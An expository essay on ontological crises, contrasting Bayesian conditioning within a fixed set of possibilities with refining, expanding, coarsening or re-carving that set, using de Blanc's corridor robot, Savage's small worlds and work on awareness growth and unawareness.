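# Ontological crises and ordinary belief updating: learning within a set of possibilities versus replacing it

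## Learning within a fixed set of possibilities

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives evidence. The agent begins with a list of possibilities and a probability for each. It then assigns zero probability to the possibilities that the evidence excludes and raises its confidence in the rest, but the list itself does not change. Sometimes an agent discovers that the list was wrong, because it omitted the truth or divided the world into the wrong categories. The agent then needs a new list, and if its goals referred to items on the old one, it may no longer be clear what would count as achieving them.

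Peter de Blanc named that predicament an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states, objects and properties used in a model to describe the world. Decision theorists, philosophers who study degrees of belief, economists who model "unawareness" and researchers on the foundations of artificial agents have all worked on parts of the problem. Most of them start from the same framework of states, probabilities and utilities.

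### States, events and hypotheses

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972), the statistician Leonard Savage defined a state of the world as a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. By "the world" Savage meant only the object that a person is concerned about, such as an egg or a dozen eggs. One egg has two states, rotten and good, so a dozen eggs have 2¹² = 4,096 states. Exactly one state is the true one. All the states together make up the state space, and an event is a set of states. The event "exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten" contains 12 states, and "at least one is rotten" contains 4,095.

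Philosophers more often speak of propositions than of events. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe an agent's beliefs by a probability function over a collection of propositions that is closed under "and", "or" and "not", so an agent with opinions about A and B also has opinions about "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". On the common reading, a proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true, so propositions and events are equivalent for present purposes.

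In de Blanc's example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can try to move left or right, but it stays in place if it tries to move past either end. It cannot see which cell it occupies. Each observation is a sensor reading of "left end", "right end" or "neither". The robot's goal is to be at the right end.

| Cell | Reading | Cell after moving left | Cell after moving right |
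|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | neither | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | neither | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | right end | 3 | 4 |

De Blanc calls this kind of ontology a finite state model. In general, the moves and readings can both be random, so a model with n hidden states needs an n × n matrix of transition probabilities for each action and one matrix for the probability of each reading in each state. The corridor has two 4 × 4 matrices for the moves and one 3 × 4 matrix for the readings, and every entry is 0 or 1. The table above contains the same information.

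The four cells are states. The model as a whole, with its rules for moving and seeing, is a hypothesis, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to observations, here by way of internal states. A robot can be unsure about either. It may accept the four-cell model but not know where in the corridor it is, or it may be unsure whether to accept that model or a rival with the same four cells and a slippery floor, on which one move in ten fails. The hypotheses among which it divides its belief form its hypothesis space. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the state within a model, then asks whether one could drop the distinction by combining everything into a single large model. For many calculations that is harmless, but the distinction is still useful because an agent can have a good list of cells for one corridor and no hypothesis at all about another.

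### Conditioning

The probabilities that an agent holds before it receives a piece of evidence are its prior. Conditioning is the rule for moving from the prior to new probabilities. Write P for the old probabilities and P′ for the new ones. If the agent learns E and nothing more, then for every proposition A

P′(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

Steele and Stefánsson split the rule into two parts:

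- Certainty: P′(E) = 1. The agent is now sure of what it has learned.
- Rigidity: P′(A | E) = P(A | E). Probabilities conditional on what it has learned stay as they were.

The two parts together are equivalent to the formula. Once E has probability 1, no probability remains outside E, so P′(A) equals P′(A | E), which equals P(A | E) by Rigidity. Conversely, substituting E for A in the formula gives P′(E) = P(E | E) = 1, and Rigidity follows because the formula multiplies all the old probabilities inside E by the same factor. Separating the two parts shows why the rule is conservative. Evidence changes the agent's confidence in E, and every other change follows from that one.

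The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the same rule as a procedure in which the agent sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with the evidence E to zero, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. The scaling keeps the ratios between the remaining possibilities fixed, because E alone gives no reason to favour one of them over another. An agent that thought one of them twice as likely as another before learning E should still think so afterwards.

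Suppose the robot gives each cell a prior probability of 1/4. Its sensor reads "neither". Cells 1 and 4 would have given a different reading, so their probabilities drop to zero. The reading "neither" had probability 1/2, so the probabilities of cells 2 and 3 each rise to (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2. The robot then moves one cell to the right, so it now gives cells 3 and 4 a probability of 1/2 each. The sensor reads "right end". Only cell 4 gives that reading, so the robot is certain that it is in cell 4 and that it was in cell 3 before it moved.

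This alternation of moving and looking is routine in robotics. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to choosing actions when an agent cannot observe the state directly. Lecture notes from MIT, *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains*, call the distribution over states a belief state and compute each new one from the previous belief, the action and the observation. The notes also state a theorem that makes the method practical. An agent that knows its current belief state can forget its past actions and observations, because they would add nothing to its predictions.

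One can describe the whole episode as learning about the starting cell, even though the shift along the corridor may not look like conditioning. A robot that looks, moves right and looks again will read "left end, neither" if it started in cell 1, "neither, neither" from cell 2, "neither, right end" from cell 3 and "right end, right end" from cell 4. All four histories were possible from the outset, each with probability 1/4, and the two readings ruled out three of them.

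Conditioning applies to hypotheses in the same way. Suppose the robot gives the slippery-floor model a probability of 1/10 and the ordinary model 9/10, then tries to move right from cell 1. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the total probability of the observation. If the move succeeds, the probability of the slippery-floor model falls from 1/10 to 0.09 / 0.99, or 1/11. If the robot stays put, it rises to 1, because the ordinary model gives a failed move there probability 0. This greatly changes the robot's beliefs about how the corridor works, but it is still an ordinary update because the slippery-floor model was among its hypotheses from the start.

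An update does not require certainty about the evidence either. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to cases where a proposition becomes more or less probable, dropping Certainty but keeping Rigidity. If a dim sensor leaves the robot 80 per cent confident that the reading was "neither", cells 2 and 3 get 0.4 each, while cells 1 and 4 share the remaining 0.2 in their old ratio. Jeffrey's rule still redistributes probability over a list that the agent already has, so, as Steele and Stefánsson point out, it does not help someone who has just begun to consider a new proposition.

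The rule also does not supply the prior. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, often by applying the Principle of Indifference, under which an agent spreads its belief evenly over a given set of possibilities unless it has a reason not to. The robot followed this principle when it assigned 1/4 to each of the four cells on its list. With five cells, it would have assigned 1/5 to each. The choice of states therefore shapes the robot's beliefs before any evidence comes in.

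### Goals and the fifth cell

Beliefs guide action by way of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is for the agent. In Savage's theory an act is a function that attaches an outcome to every state. Its expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, is the sum over all states of the utility of the outcome in that state times the probability of the state:

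U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s).

Suppose standing in cell 4 has utility 1 and standing anywhere else has utility 0. After the first reading of "neither", the robot considers itself equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 3. Moving right would take it to cell 3 or cell 4, with an expected utility of ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 1/2. Moving left would take it to cell 1 or cell 2, with an expected utility of 0, so the robot moves right. It assigns both its probabilities and its utilities to cells on the list.

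De Blanc then supposes that the robot discovers that the corridor has five cells. The four-cell model has 2⁴ = 16 events, including "the robot is in cell 1 or cell 2" and "the robot is not in cell 4", but none of them is the event that there are five cells. The discovery, perhaps prompted by a series of readings that the four-cell model could not explain, results in a different model, with 5 × 5 matrices in place of the 4 × 4 ones.

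The utility function has the same problem as the beliefs, because it assigned a number to each of four states and the robot now describes its situation with five different ones. In de Blanc's definition of an ontological crisis, the agent's original goal "may not be well-defined" on the new ontology, and the agent must resolve this before it can plan towards the goal. Most people would say the robot should still go to the right end, and de Blanc agrees, but the function as written does not include that instruction, so someone has to translate it. De Blanc also gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a given temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If that agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it is not obvious how it should rate any state.

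A change of ontology need not cause a crisis. De Blanc treats the robot's sensor readings and motor commands as fixed features of its body, shared by every model it might adopt. A goal of receiving the reading "right end" would therefore have needed no translation when the model changed from four cells to five. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about what happens in its surroundings, not about its inputs. The crisis is a risk for agents whose goals concern the world as their model describes it.

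### Savage's small worlds

A programmer chose the robot's four cells. Savage knew that every application of his theory begins with someone listing the possible states, and he used an omelet to discuss this step. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and you must decide whether to break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states, a good sixth egg and a rotten one. But if you don't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, knowing the state doesn't settle the outcome. Savage's answer was to use four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the sixth egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought it obvious that this remedy works in the greatest generality, but it works only for doubts that somebody has already thought of.

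Savage acknowledged that no one can think of everything. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to survey every conceivable policy for the rest of their life, in light of every unknown state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, as is even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess in that way. People instead confine their attention to a small world, simple enough for them to look before they leap within it. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing small worlds and believed the choice might be a matter of "judgment and experience".

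Savage objected to avoiding the choice by adopting the largest world, "the entire history of the universe", once and for all. He conceded that using a larger world than one needs does no harm in principle. But he considered that description vague, and thought experience in mathematics and philosophy suggested that one cannot make it precise without losing its universality.

His small worlds ignore some distinctions between states of the large world but leave no states out, so the truth always lies in one of the small world's states. If only one egg in the dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world that contains just that egg, and it corresponds to 2,048 states of the world of all twelve.

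Even so, a coarse description of the world can lead to errors. A definite outcome in a small world, such as winning a car, is a gamble in the large one, because the car's value depends on things the small world ignores. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. For example, Jones thinks a warm summer and a cold one equally likely, and he prefers a convertible to a sedan by 3 units of utility if the summer is warm and by 1 unit if it is cold. A bet that gives him the convertible instead of the sedan is then worth 1.5 units to him if it pays off in a warm summer and 0.5 if it pays off in a cold one. An observer who assumed that each car's value was the same in either summer would infer from Jones's bets that he gives a warm summer a probability of 3/4. Savage thought such errors unlikely, but he admitted that he could find no usable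 test for them, because the condition that rules them out refers to the large world, which nobody can survey.

The importance of this restriction is disputed. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) accuses later Bayesians of dropping it without argument. On his reading, conditioning is compelling in a small world because the agent has already considered every piece of information it might receive and made its opinions about all of them consistent. Departing from the rule later would contradict a judgement the agent made with full foresight. If the agent could not do that work beforehand, an event whose implications it never explored may give it good reason to think again from the beginning. Binmore remarks that nobody would say Newton ought to have explored the possibility that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. He holds that in science we cannot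 even guess which state spaces people will later find reasonable.

The formal theory leaves open what the states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory lists several readings: the states may be all the logically possible ones, those the modeller recognises, or those the decision-maker recognises. The entry favours the last for describing the decision-maker's own reasoning, since a person can hardly reason with states that have never occurred to them. On that reading, the robot's state space has four members, even if the programmer watching it can count five cells.

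## Four ways a set of possibilities can change

When the robot discovers the fifth cell, it replaces its old state space, S, with a new one, S′. How much of its old beliefs and goals it can keep depends on how the states in the two spaces correspond.

Say that a new state matches an old one if both could correctly describe the same situation. "A paperback novel" matches "a novel" but not "a collection of poems". The pattern of matches gives four basic kinds of change:

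- Refinement: every new state matches exactly one old state, and at least one old state matches several new ones. This gives a function q from S′ onto S, which takes each new state to the old state it is a version of.
- Expansion: some new states match no old state, and each of the others matches exactly one. The function q covers only part of S′.
- Coarsening: every old state matches exactly one new state, and at least one new state matches several old ones. The function runs the other way, from S onto S′.
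- Re-carving: some new state matches several old ones, and some old state matches several new ones. There is no function in either direction.

A function here has to follow the matches, because one can always pair the members of two lists arbitrarily. The function then determines what carries over, unless the agent has a separate reason to revise its opinions.

| Change | Old events | Old probabilities | Old utilities |
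|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | All have exact counterparts | Fix the total for each old state, but not how to divide it | Give every new state a value, if the new distinctions don't matter |
| Expansion | Have counterparts, but "not" changes its meaning | Fix ratios between old states at most | Give the added states no value |
| Coarsening | Survive only if they never divide a merged state | Fix every new probability | Fix a value only where the merged states had equal value |
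| Re-carving | Mostly have only approximations | Give upper and lower bounds | Give upper and lower bounds |

*Generalised models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar list of relations between sets of possible worlds. It includes refinement, coarsening, "inclusion" (which adds worlds) and "restriction" (which removes them). The post classes a Bayesian update as a restriction. The robot's reading of "neither", for example, only removed cells 1 and 4.

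### Films and books

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate refinement and expansion with a trip to the cinema. You know that the cinema shows one international film each evening, but not which one, and you are considering two languages and two genres. In the refinement case, you realise that your enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is, because your French and German are poor. In the expansion case, you start from the same original list and realise that the film could be a drama.

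| Space | Languages | Difficulty | Genres | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | French, German | not considered | thriller, comedy | 4 |
| Difficulty added | French, German | high, low | thriller, comedy | 8 |
| Drama added | French, German | not considered | thriller, comedy, drama | 6 |

Adding difficulty is a refinement. The map q takes both the difficult and the easy French thriller to "French thriller". The counterpart of an old event is the set of all new states that q takes into it. "The film is in French" used to contain two states and now contains four, but it is true in the same situations as before. "And", "or" and "not" also carry over, so the old events keep all their logical relations.

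Suppose you gave each of the four original possibilities a probability of 1/4. If you keep those opinions, the two versions of the French thriller share 1/4 between them, but nothing in the old probabilities tells you whether to give them 1/8 each or 1/5 and 1/20. Utilities seem to carry over completely. De Blanc translates a goal by composing the old utility function with a map from the new ontology to the old, which for a refinement means

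u′(s′) = u(q(s′)).

Every new state then has the value of the old state it came from. *Technical model refinement formalism*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the same equation to carry a reward function into a better model. But under this equation the new distinction doesn't affect value, and you noticed language difficulty because it affects your enjoyment. An easy French thriller and a difficult one would have the same value, even though you now prefer the easy one.

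Adding drama is an expansion. The map covers only four of the six new states, because "French drama" and "German drama" match nothing on the old list. "Thriller or comedy" used to be certain and could now be false. If the four old states each kept their probability of 1/4, no probability would remain for the dramas. If you give dramas a total of 1/10, the old states must share the other 9/10. You could cut each from 1/4 to 9/40, although philosophers dispute whether you should always cut them by the same factor. The old utility function assigns no value to dramas.

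Even "the film is in French" could now mean either the two French possibilities you had in mind before or the three you recognise now. Steele and Stefánsson take the second view. They hold that a proposition can stay the same while the set of possibilities in which it is true changes.

The exact definitions start from basic propositions, which here are French, German, Thriller and Comedy. Four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations of true and false, of which you regard four as consistent. The length of a possibility is the number of basic propositions true in it. A refinement increases the number of possibilities and makes at least some of them longer, as when "French, Thriller" becomes "French, Thriller, High". An expansion increases the number without making any longer. The number of possibilities alone is not enough to distinguish a refinement from an expansion. If only French films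 came in two levels of difficulty, the refinement would produce six possibilities, the same number as adding drama.

On this construction, the old and new spaces strictly have no members in common, because each possibility assigns a truth value to every basic proposition. Even "French thriller" becomes a different possibility when Drama is added, since it must now assign "false" to Drama. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that we should think of any such change as replacing the whole space. We can say that an old possibility has survived only if we match it with a new one by its description.

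The changes can also happen together. If you think of drama and difficulty at once, you have 12 possibilities. The map covers eight of them, sending two to each of the original four.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, sorts the cases differently. Awareness growth means coming to entertain a proposition that one could not previously represent. In de Canson's example, someone has received a wrapped book and is wondering whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. This person has never heard of short stories. Three things might happen:

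- Orthogonal growth: the recipient realises that the book could be a paperback or a hardback, which makes four possibilities.
- Internal growth: the recipient realises that poems can be in verse or in prose, which makes three possibilities.
- Lateral growth: the recipient realises that the book could be a collection of short stories, which also makes three.

Orthogonal and internal growth are both refinements. Orthogonal growth adds a distinction that divides all the old possibilities, while internal growth adds one that divides a single possibility. Lateral growth counts as an expansion under the definitions above, though de Canson argues that it is really a refinement of an unstated "something else" possibility.

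### Coarsening and re-carving

Suppose the robot stops distinguishing cell 3 from cell 4, perhaps to save memory. Its new probability for the merged cell is the sum of the two old ones. It can still represent "cell 3 or cell 4" but can no longer represent its goal, "cell 4". Cell 3 had a utility of 0 and cell 4 had a utility of 1. If the robot thinks the two cells are equally likely, it can give the merged cell their average, 1/2, but that number depends on its present beliefs and would be wrong if they changed. The value of the convertible in Savage's example had the same problem, because it depended on the weather.

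*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) gives an example of re-carving. One trader thinks about the price of oil in steps of 10 dollars, and another in steps of 100 yuan, which the example sets equal to 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" is therefore between 75 and 105 dollars, and no combination of the first trader's 10-dollar bands covers exactly that range. The paper's model covers communication between two people, or between one person's earlier and later selves.

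The dollar trader can approximate the yuan range from inside or outside. The inner translation is the widest dollar range that fits inside it, 80 to 100 dollars. The outer translation is the narrowest dollar range that contains it, 70 to 110 dollars. Some statements do translate exactly, such as "between 400 and 600 yuan", which is 60 to 90 dollars.

When translation is inexact, the old probabilities give only bounds on the new ones. If the dollar trader assigns 1/10 to each ten-dollar band from 50 to 150 dollars, the probability of a price between 500 and 700 yuan (75 to 105 dollars) is somewhere from 2/10 to 4/10. Goals become ambiguous in the same way. A trader who wants a price of at least 80 dollars can't tell whether a price between 500 and 600 yuan (75 to 90 dollars) is high enough.

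In this example, a joint space of five-dollar steps serves both traders. It includes every boundary that either of them uses, so one could go from dollars to yuan by refining to five-dollar steps and then coarsening. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that such a space exists exactly when the two languages have inner and outer translations that meet three conditions. One condition, which makes the two directions of translation agree, is that a yuan statement implies the inner translation of a dollar statement if and only if the yuan statement's outer translation implies that dollar statement. An agent that goes straight to the new bands without forming the finer ones has no function for transferring its opinions to them.

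Re-carving can also occur together with expansion. Suppose only the yuan trader knows that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic. "Below 200 yuan" then has the inner translation "below 30 dollars" but no outer translation, because nothing the dollar trader can say allows for a negative price.

### Cases that test the definitions

If the robot renumbers its cells from right to left, each new state matches exactly one old state and vice versa. Nothing has split, merged or appeared, so the ontology is unchanged. De Blanc requires any translation between models to depend on their structure and not on their labels. Adding a new term can also leave the set of possibilities unchanged. *Generalised models* describes a toy gas whose pressure and volume each take whole-number values from 1 to 4 and whose temperature is their product. The gas has 16 possible worlds,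 and it still has 16 after one adds a variable with a different name that always equals temperature.

A new law can also leave the set of states unchanged. If the robot learns that the floor is slippery, it still recognises the same four cells, so its goal still makes sense. But its hypothesis space has expanded, because its list of models did not include a slippery floor. *Technical model refinement formalism* gives a similar example from optics, in which a better law of refraction uses the sine of an angle instead of the angle itself. The better law covers the same situations and improves only the probabilities. Classifying a discovery therefore requires specifying whether one means the space of states or the space of hypotheses.

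Sometimes an agent discovers that two names refer to the same object. In de Canson's example, a reader thinks a book could be by bell hooks or by Gloria Jean Watkins, not knowing that they are the same person. On learning this, the reader merges two states into one, which is a coarsening. The probability of the merged state is the sum of the two old probabilities. But if the reader was hoping for a book by hooks and had no interest in Watkins, the old utility function gives the merged state two conflicting values.

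This classification assumes that the reader had never considered whether hooks and Watkins were the same person. Someone who had wondered about it would already have separate states for "same person" and "different people", and could learn the answer by conditioning. The classification also assumes that states represent possibilities as the reader sees them. If states are instead ways the world could really have been, there was never a state in which hooks wrote the book and Watkins did not. De Canson notes that many Bayesians reject that reading of states because people treat such cases as distinct.

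A list of old possibilities and a list of new ones do not always determine how the old map onto the new. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) imagines that you are staying in a flat where a landlord lives with his tenant, Bob. You hear singing in the shower and think it is either the landlord or Bob. It then occurs to you that there could be another tenant. If your old possibility was "a tenant is singing", the new idea splits it, which is a refinement. If it was "Bob is singing", the other tenant falls outside it, which is an expansion. You had no reason to distinguish the two descriptions because you thought Bob was the only tenant.

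The robot's corridor is ambiguous in the same way. Keeping the four old cells and adding a fifth on the right would be an expansion. The robot's goal would then be to stand one step short of the new right end, which de Blanc finds only faintly plausible. Alternatively, one could match the old ends to the new ends and fit the three new middle cells to the two old ones. The best map that de Blanc's program found does this. It matches the second new cell to the second old cell and the fourth new cell to the third old cell, and it divides the third new cell about equally between the two old middle cells. Under this map, the change is a re-carving, because one new cell matches two old ones and each old middle cell matches two new ones.

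Special relativity is a harder case. In Newtonian physics, all observers agree on whether two events happen at the same time, but in special relativity the answer can depend on how the observer is moving. Suppose lightning strikes two points 300 kilometres apart on a railway, at the same moment by clocks on the ground. For a passenger travelling along the line at 30 metres per second, the strikes are about a tenth of a nanosecond apart, and neither timing is more correct than the other.

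Taken by itself, the loss of absolute simultaneity is a coarsening. If each old state contains everything a relativistic description does, plus a fact about which observers are truly at rest and so have clocks that show the true time, then dropping this fact merges all the states that differ only in it. "The two strikes were simultaneous" then has no counterpart among the new possibilities, because it is true in some of the merged states and false in others. "Light from one strike could have reached the other point before lightning struck there" keeps its meaning, because all observers agree about it. An agent whose goal is to ring two distant bells at the same moment would have to decide whose clocks to use.

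The full move from Newton to Einstein involves more than that one fact. Steele and Stefánsson treat it as an expansion of the list of fundamental theories, which is right for the hypothesis space, but there may be no exact map between the states within the theories. *Generalised models* points out that physicists adopted relativity because they found that it nearly agrees with Newtonian mechanics at low energies and is more accurate where the two differ, not because the two were views of one underlying reality. The post therefore allows imperfect matches and measures how much the two probability distributions would have to change to make a match exact. *Technical model refinement formalism* calls it "splintering" when an old feature has no single natural extension to the new model. One of its examples is inertial mass, when one tries to project general relativity onto Newtonian mechanics.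 The four definitions assume exact matches, so they describe such changes only approximately.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in his late work that a scientific revolution changes a community's taxonomy, the system of kinds into which it sorts things. Followers of Ptolemy counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. After Copernicus, the Earth was a planet, the Sun a star and the Moon a satellite. The new kind "planet" includes members of two old kinds, and the members of the old kind "planet" are now split among three new kinds. If we apply the definitions to kinds of object instead of states, this change is a re-carving.

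One could still list the heavenly bodies individually and say where each belongs in either system, much as five-dollar steps work for both oil traders. Kuhn would not have accepted the result as a common taxonomy, because he held that two kinds in a working taxonomy cannot overlap unless one contains the other. Placing a thing in a kind creates expectations about how it will behave, and placing it in two overlapping kinds could create conflicting expectations. In his view, a historian can learn both systems but cannot merge them. If Kuhn was right, an agent may be unable to use the joint space as its own ontology, even when an outside observer can construct it.

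### A lattice of state spaces

Economists have a model that holds many spaces at once. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) showed that in a standard state-space model, under some basic assumptions about unawareness, an agent that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, therefore replaced the single space with a lattice of separate ones. The spaces differ in how much they can express, and for any group of them there is a least expressive space that is at least as rich as every member. A projection maps each richer space onto each poorer one. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes projecting as "erasing" the facts that the poorer space cannot express, and connects it with Savage's small worlds.

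With three facts, p, q and r, there are eight spaces, one for each subset of the facts. The richest space has eight states, such as "p true, q false, r true", and the poorest has a single blank state. Together the eight spaces have 27 states. The event "r is true" consists of the state "r true" in the space that contains only r, plus every state in a richer space that projects onto it, which makes nine states in total. The event "r is false" also has nine states. The remaining nine states are in neither event because they belong to spaces that leave out r. An agent is unaware of r when all the states it considers possible are among those nine.

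Heifetz and colleagues use the model to explain how two rational people can disagree about a price. The owner of a firm knows that there may be a lawsuit but is unaware of a possible valuable innovation. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each reasons within a two-state space, and both spaces are projections of a four-state space that neither person has in mind.

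Moving up the lattice is refinement and moving down is coarsening. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) similarly describes the model as a set of partial specifications of the world that agents can know at coarser or finer grain. The owner's and the buyer's spaces are re-carvings of each other, since the innovation might occur with or without the lawsuit. The lattice always contains a joint space for such a pair, so it does not represent a re-carving that lacks one.

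The projections link each poorer state to the richer states that correspond to it, but they need not determine how much those richer states are worth. In Schipper's version, an act assigns a sum of money to every state in every space. Buying the firm can therefore have one payoff in a state that leaves out the lawsuit and different payoffs in the richer states that project onto it. The modeller specifies each payoff separately instead of deriving the new ones from the old.

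The lattice cannot represent expansion, because every state in a richer space must project onto some state in each poorer one. To represent your discovery that the film could be a drama, the modeller would have to include a state in the original space where the film is neither a thriller nor a comedy, and your original list had no such state.

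## Why conditioning cannot reach a possibility outside its space

If your list of possible films contains only French and German thrillers and comedies, nothing you learn about those films will add a drama to it. Evidence can only cross possibilities off, so something else has to add new ones. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) write that the Bayesian universe only shrinks, because each piece of evidence replaces the state space with a subset of it. They point out that people also experience their universe expanding, as when they get used to things that were once inconceivable.

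### The argument

The case against conditioning rests on four claims:

1. Conditioning takes its evidence from the agent's existing collection of propositions and assigns new probabilities to that same collection.
2. A proposition with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the agent learns.
3. An agent that is certain of "X or Y" must give probability zero to any Z that is incompatible with both.
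4. A proposition outside the collection has no probability, and therefore no conditional probability either.

The claim about zeros takes two lines to prove. Suppose that P(A) = 0 and the agent learns some E with P(E) > 0. Then

P(A and E) ≤ P(A) = 0, because "A and E" implies A, so

P′(A) = P(A and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

The claim about Z holds because the probabilities of incompatible propositions add, so P(X or Y) + P(Z) cannot exceed 1. If you add "drama" to your list of possible genres but stay certain of "thriller or comedy", no poster or review can raise the probability of a drama above zero. Before you thought of dramas, P(drama | E) had no value, not even zero, because your probability function did not cover "drama".

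Karni and Vierø's framework distinguishes possibilities missing from the state space from those assigned probability zero. A state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, which is an expansion. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8 states and splits each old state in two, which is a refinement. An agent can also discover that an act may lead to a familiar consequence that the agent had ruled out for that act. The set of conceivable states then stays the same, but a state that had probability zero now needs a positive probability.

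One of Karni and Vierø's examples of a missed link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but gave no credence to a connection between them, so conditioning would have left the probability of the true state at zero. Karni and Vierø also suppose that Columbus considered sinking, turning back and reaching India. He could not have listed the discovery of a new continent, so there was no such state in his set of possibilities for conditioning to act on.

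People often become aware of a possibility by learning that it is true. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) treats this as two updates, in which the agent first becomes aware of the proposition and then learns that it is true. Conditioning handles only the second update. If a friend tells you that tonight's film is a drama, you need a probability for "drama" before you can condition on the news.

The four claims establish that conditioning cannot add a possibility that the agent's space does not cover. They do not show that every Bayesian agent must start with too small a space. De Canson denies that orthodox Bayesianism has any difficulty with awareness growth, arguing that an agent can hold a "something else" proposition from the outset. That proposal needs separate treatment.

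### An impossible reading in the corridor

Suppose the robot is certain of the four-cell model and its sensor reads "left end", so it concludes that it is in cell 1. It moves right three times and reads the sensor again. Under the model, it is now in cell 4, so the sensor must read "right end". But the corridor has five cells, so the robot is one cell short of the right end and the sensor reads "neither".

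That reading had a probability of zero. Conditioning on it would require dividing by zero, so the rule gives the robot no new beliefs. A programmer or a different procedure has to determine what the robot should believe next.

This failure is at least easy to notice. Real motors sometimes slip, however, so a careful programmer would allow for errors. Suppose the model now states that each move fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, although the real motors never fail. After three attempted moves from cell 1, the four-cell model allows these cases:

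| Failed moves | Cell | Probability before looking | Expected reading | Probability after reading "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.970299 | right end | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.029403 | neither | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.000297 | neither | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.000001 | left end | 0 |

The reading "neither" now has a probability of 0.0297, so the robot can condition on it. It becomes 99 per cent sure that exactly one of its moves failed. It then tries to move right again. Its model gives a 98 per cent chance of reading "right end", and the robot does get that reading, because it has reached the fifth cell. The reading therefore appears to confirm the false explanation that a move failed.

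Each time someone carries the robot back to the left end, the same thing happens on the next crossing. The four-cell model gives a probability of about 0.029 to a crossing that takes exactly four moves, so ten in a row have a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. A person watching would suspect the model long before then, but conditioning cannot represent that suspicion. It divides by the probability of the evidence, which makes the probabilities of the surviving explanations add up to 1 however poorly they all predicted what happened. If the list contains only one model, its probability stays at 1.

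The error allowance has therefore made matters worse in one respect. Without it, the robot would have stopped at the first surprise.

### Conditioning on events of probability zero

Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence does not get round the problem. The agent chooses a set of incompatible propositions E₁, E₂ and so on that cover all its possibilities, gives them new probabilities, and calculates

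P′(A) = Σ P(A | Eᵢ) · P′(Eᵢ).

If P(A) = 0, then P(A | Eᵢ) = 0 for every Eᵢ that had a positive probability, so the sum is also zero. If the agent tries to raise the probability of some Eᵢ from zero, the formula requires a conditional probability that the old beliefs do not define.

A more serious escape drops the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use a conditional probability system, an idea they trace to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti. Start with a list of models. For each non-empty set F of models on the list, the system contains a probability measure μ_F, which represents what the agent would believe if it learned that the truth was somewhere in F. These measures must satisfy two conditions:

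- μ_F(F) = 1.
- μ_F(H) = μ_G(H) · μ_F(G), whenever H is a part of G and G is a part of F.

If μ_F(G) is positive, dividing the second equation by it gives the ordinary formula. If μ_F(G) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and places no restriction on μ_G, which the system includes as a separate item.

Suppose the robot's list contains a four-cell, a five-cell and a six-cell model, all without motor errors, and it starts out certain of the four-cell one. After three moves right, the reading "neither" rules out that model. The robot then switches to the measure for the remaining two, which might give 0.8 to five cells and 0.2 to six. Both models started with probability zero and now have positive probabilities, so zeros do not have to be permanent. But the new probabilities come from a second prior that someone prepared for this case, not from the old probabilities.

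Halpern and colleagues apply the method to a story about colonial India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt them, but people breed cobras to collect the money. Some escape, and the population grows. In the formal version, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. No model he believes possible allows for this result. He uses his conditional probability system to move to a model that includes breeding, and cancels the bounty.

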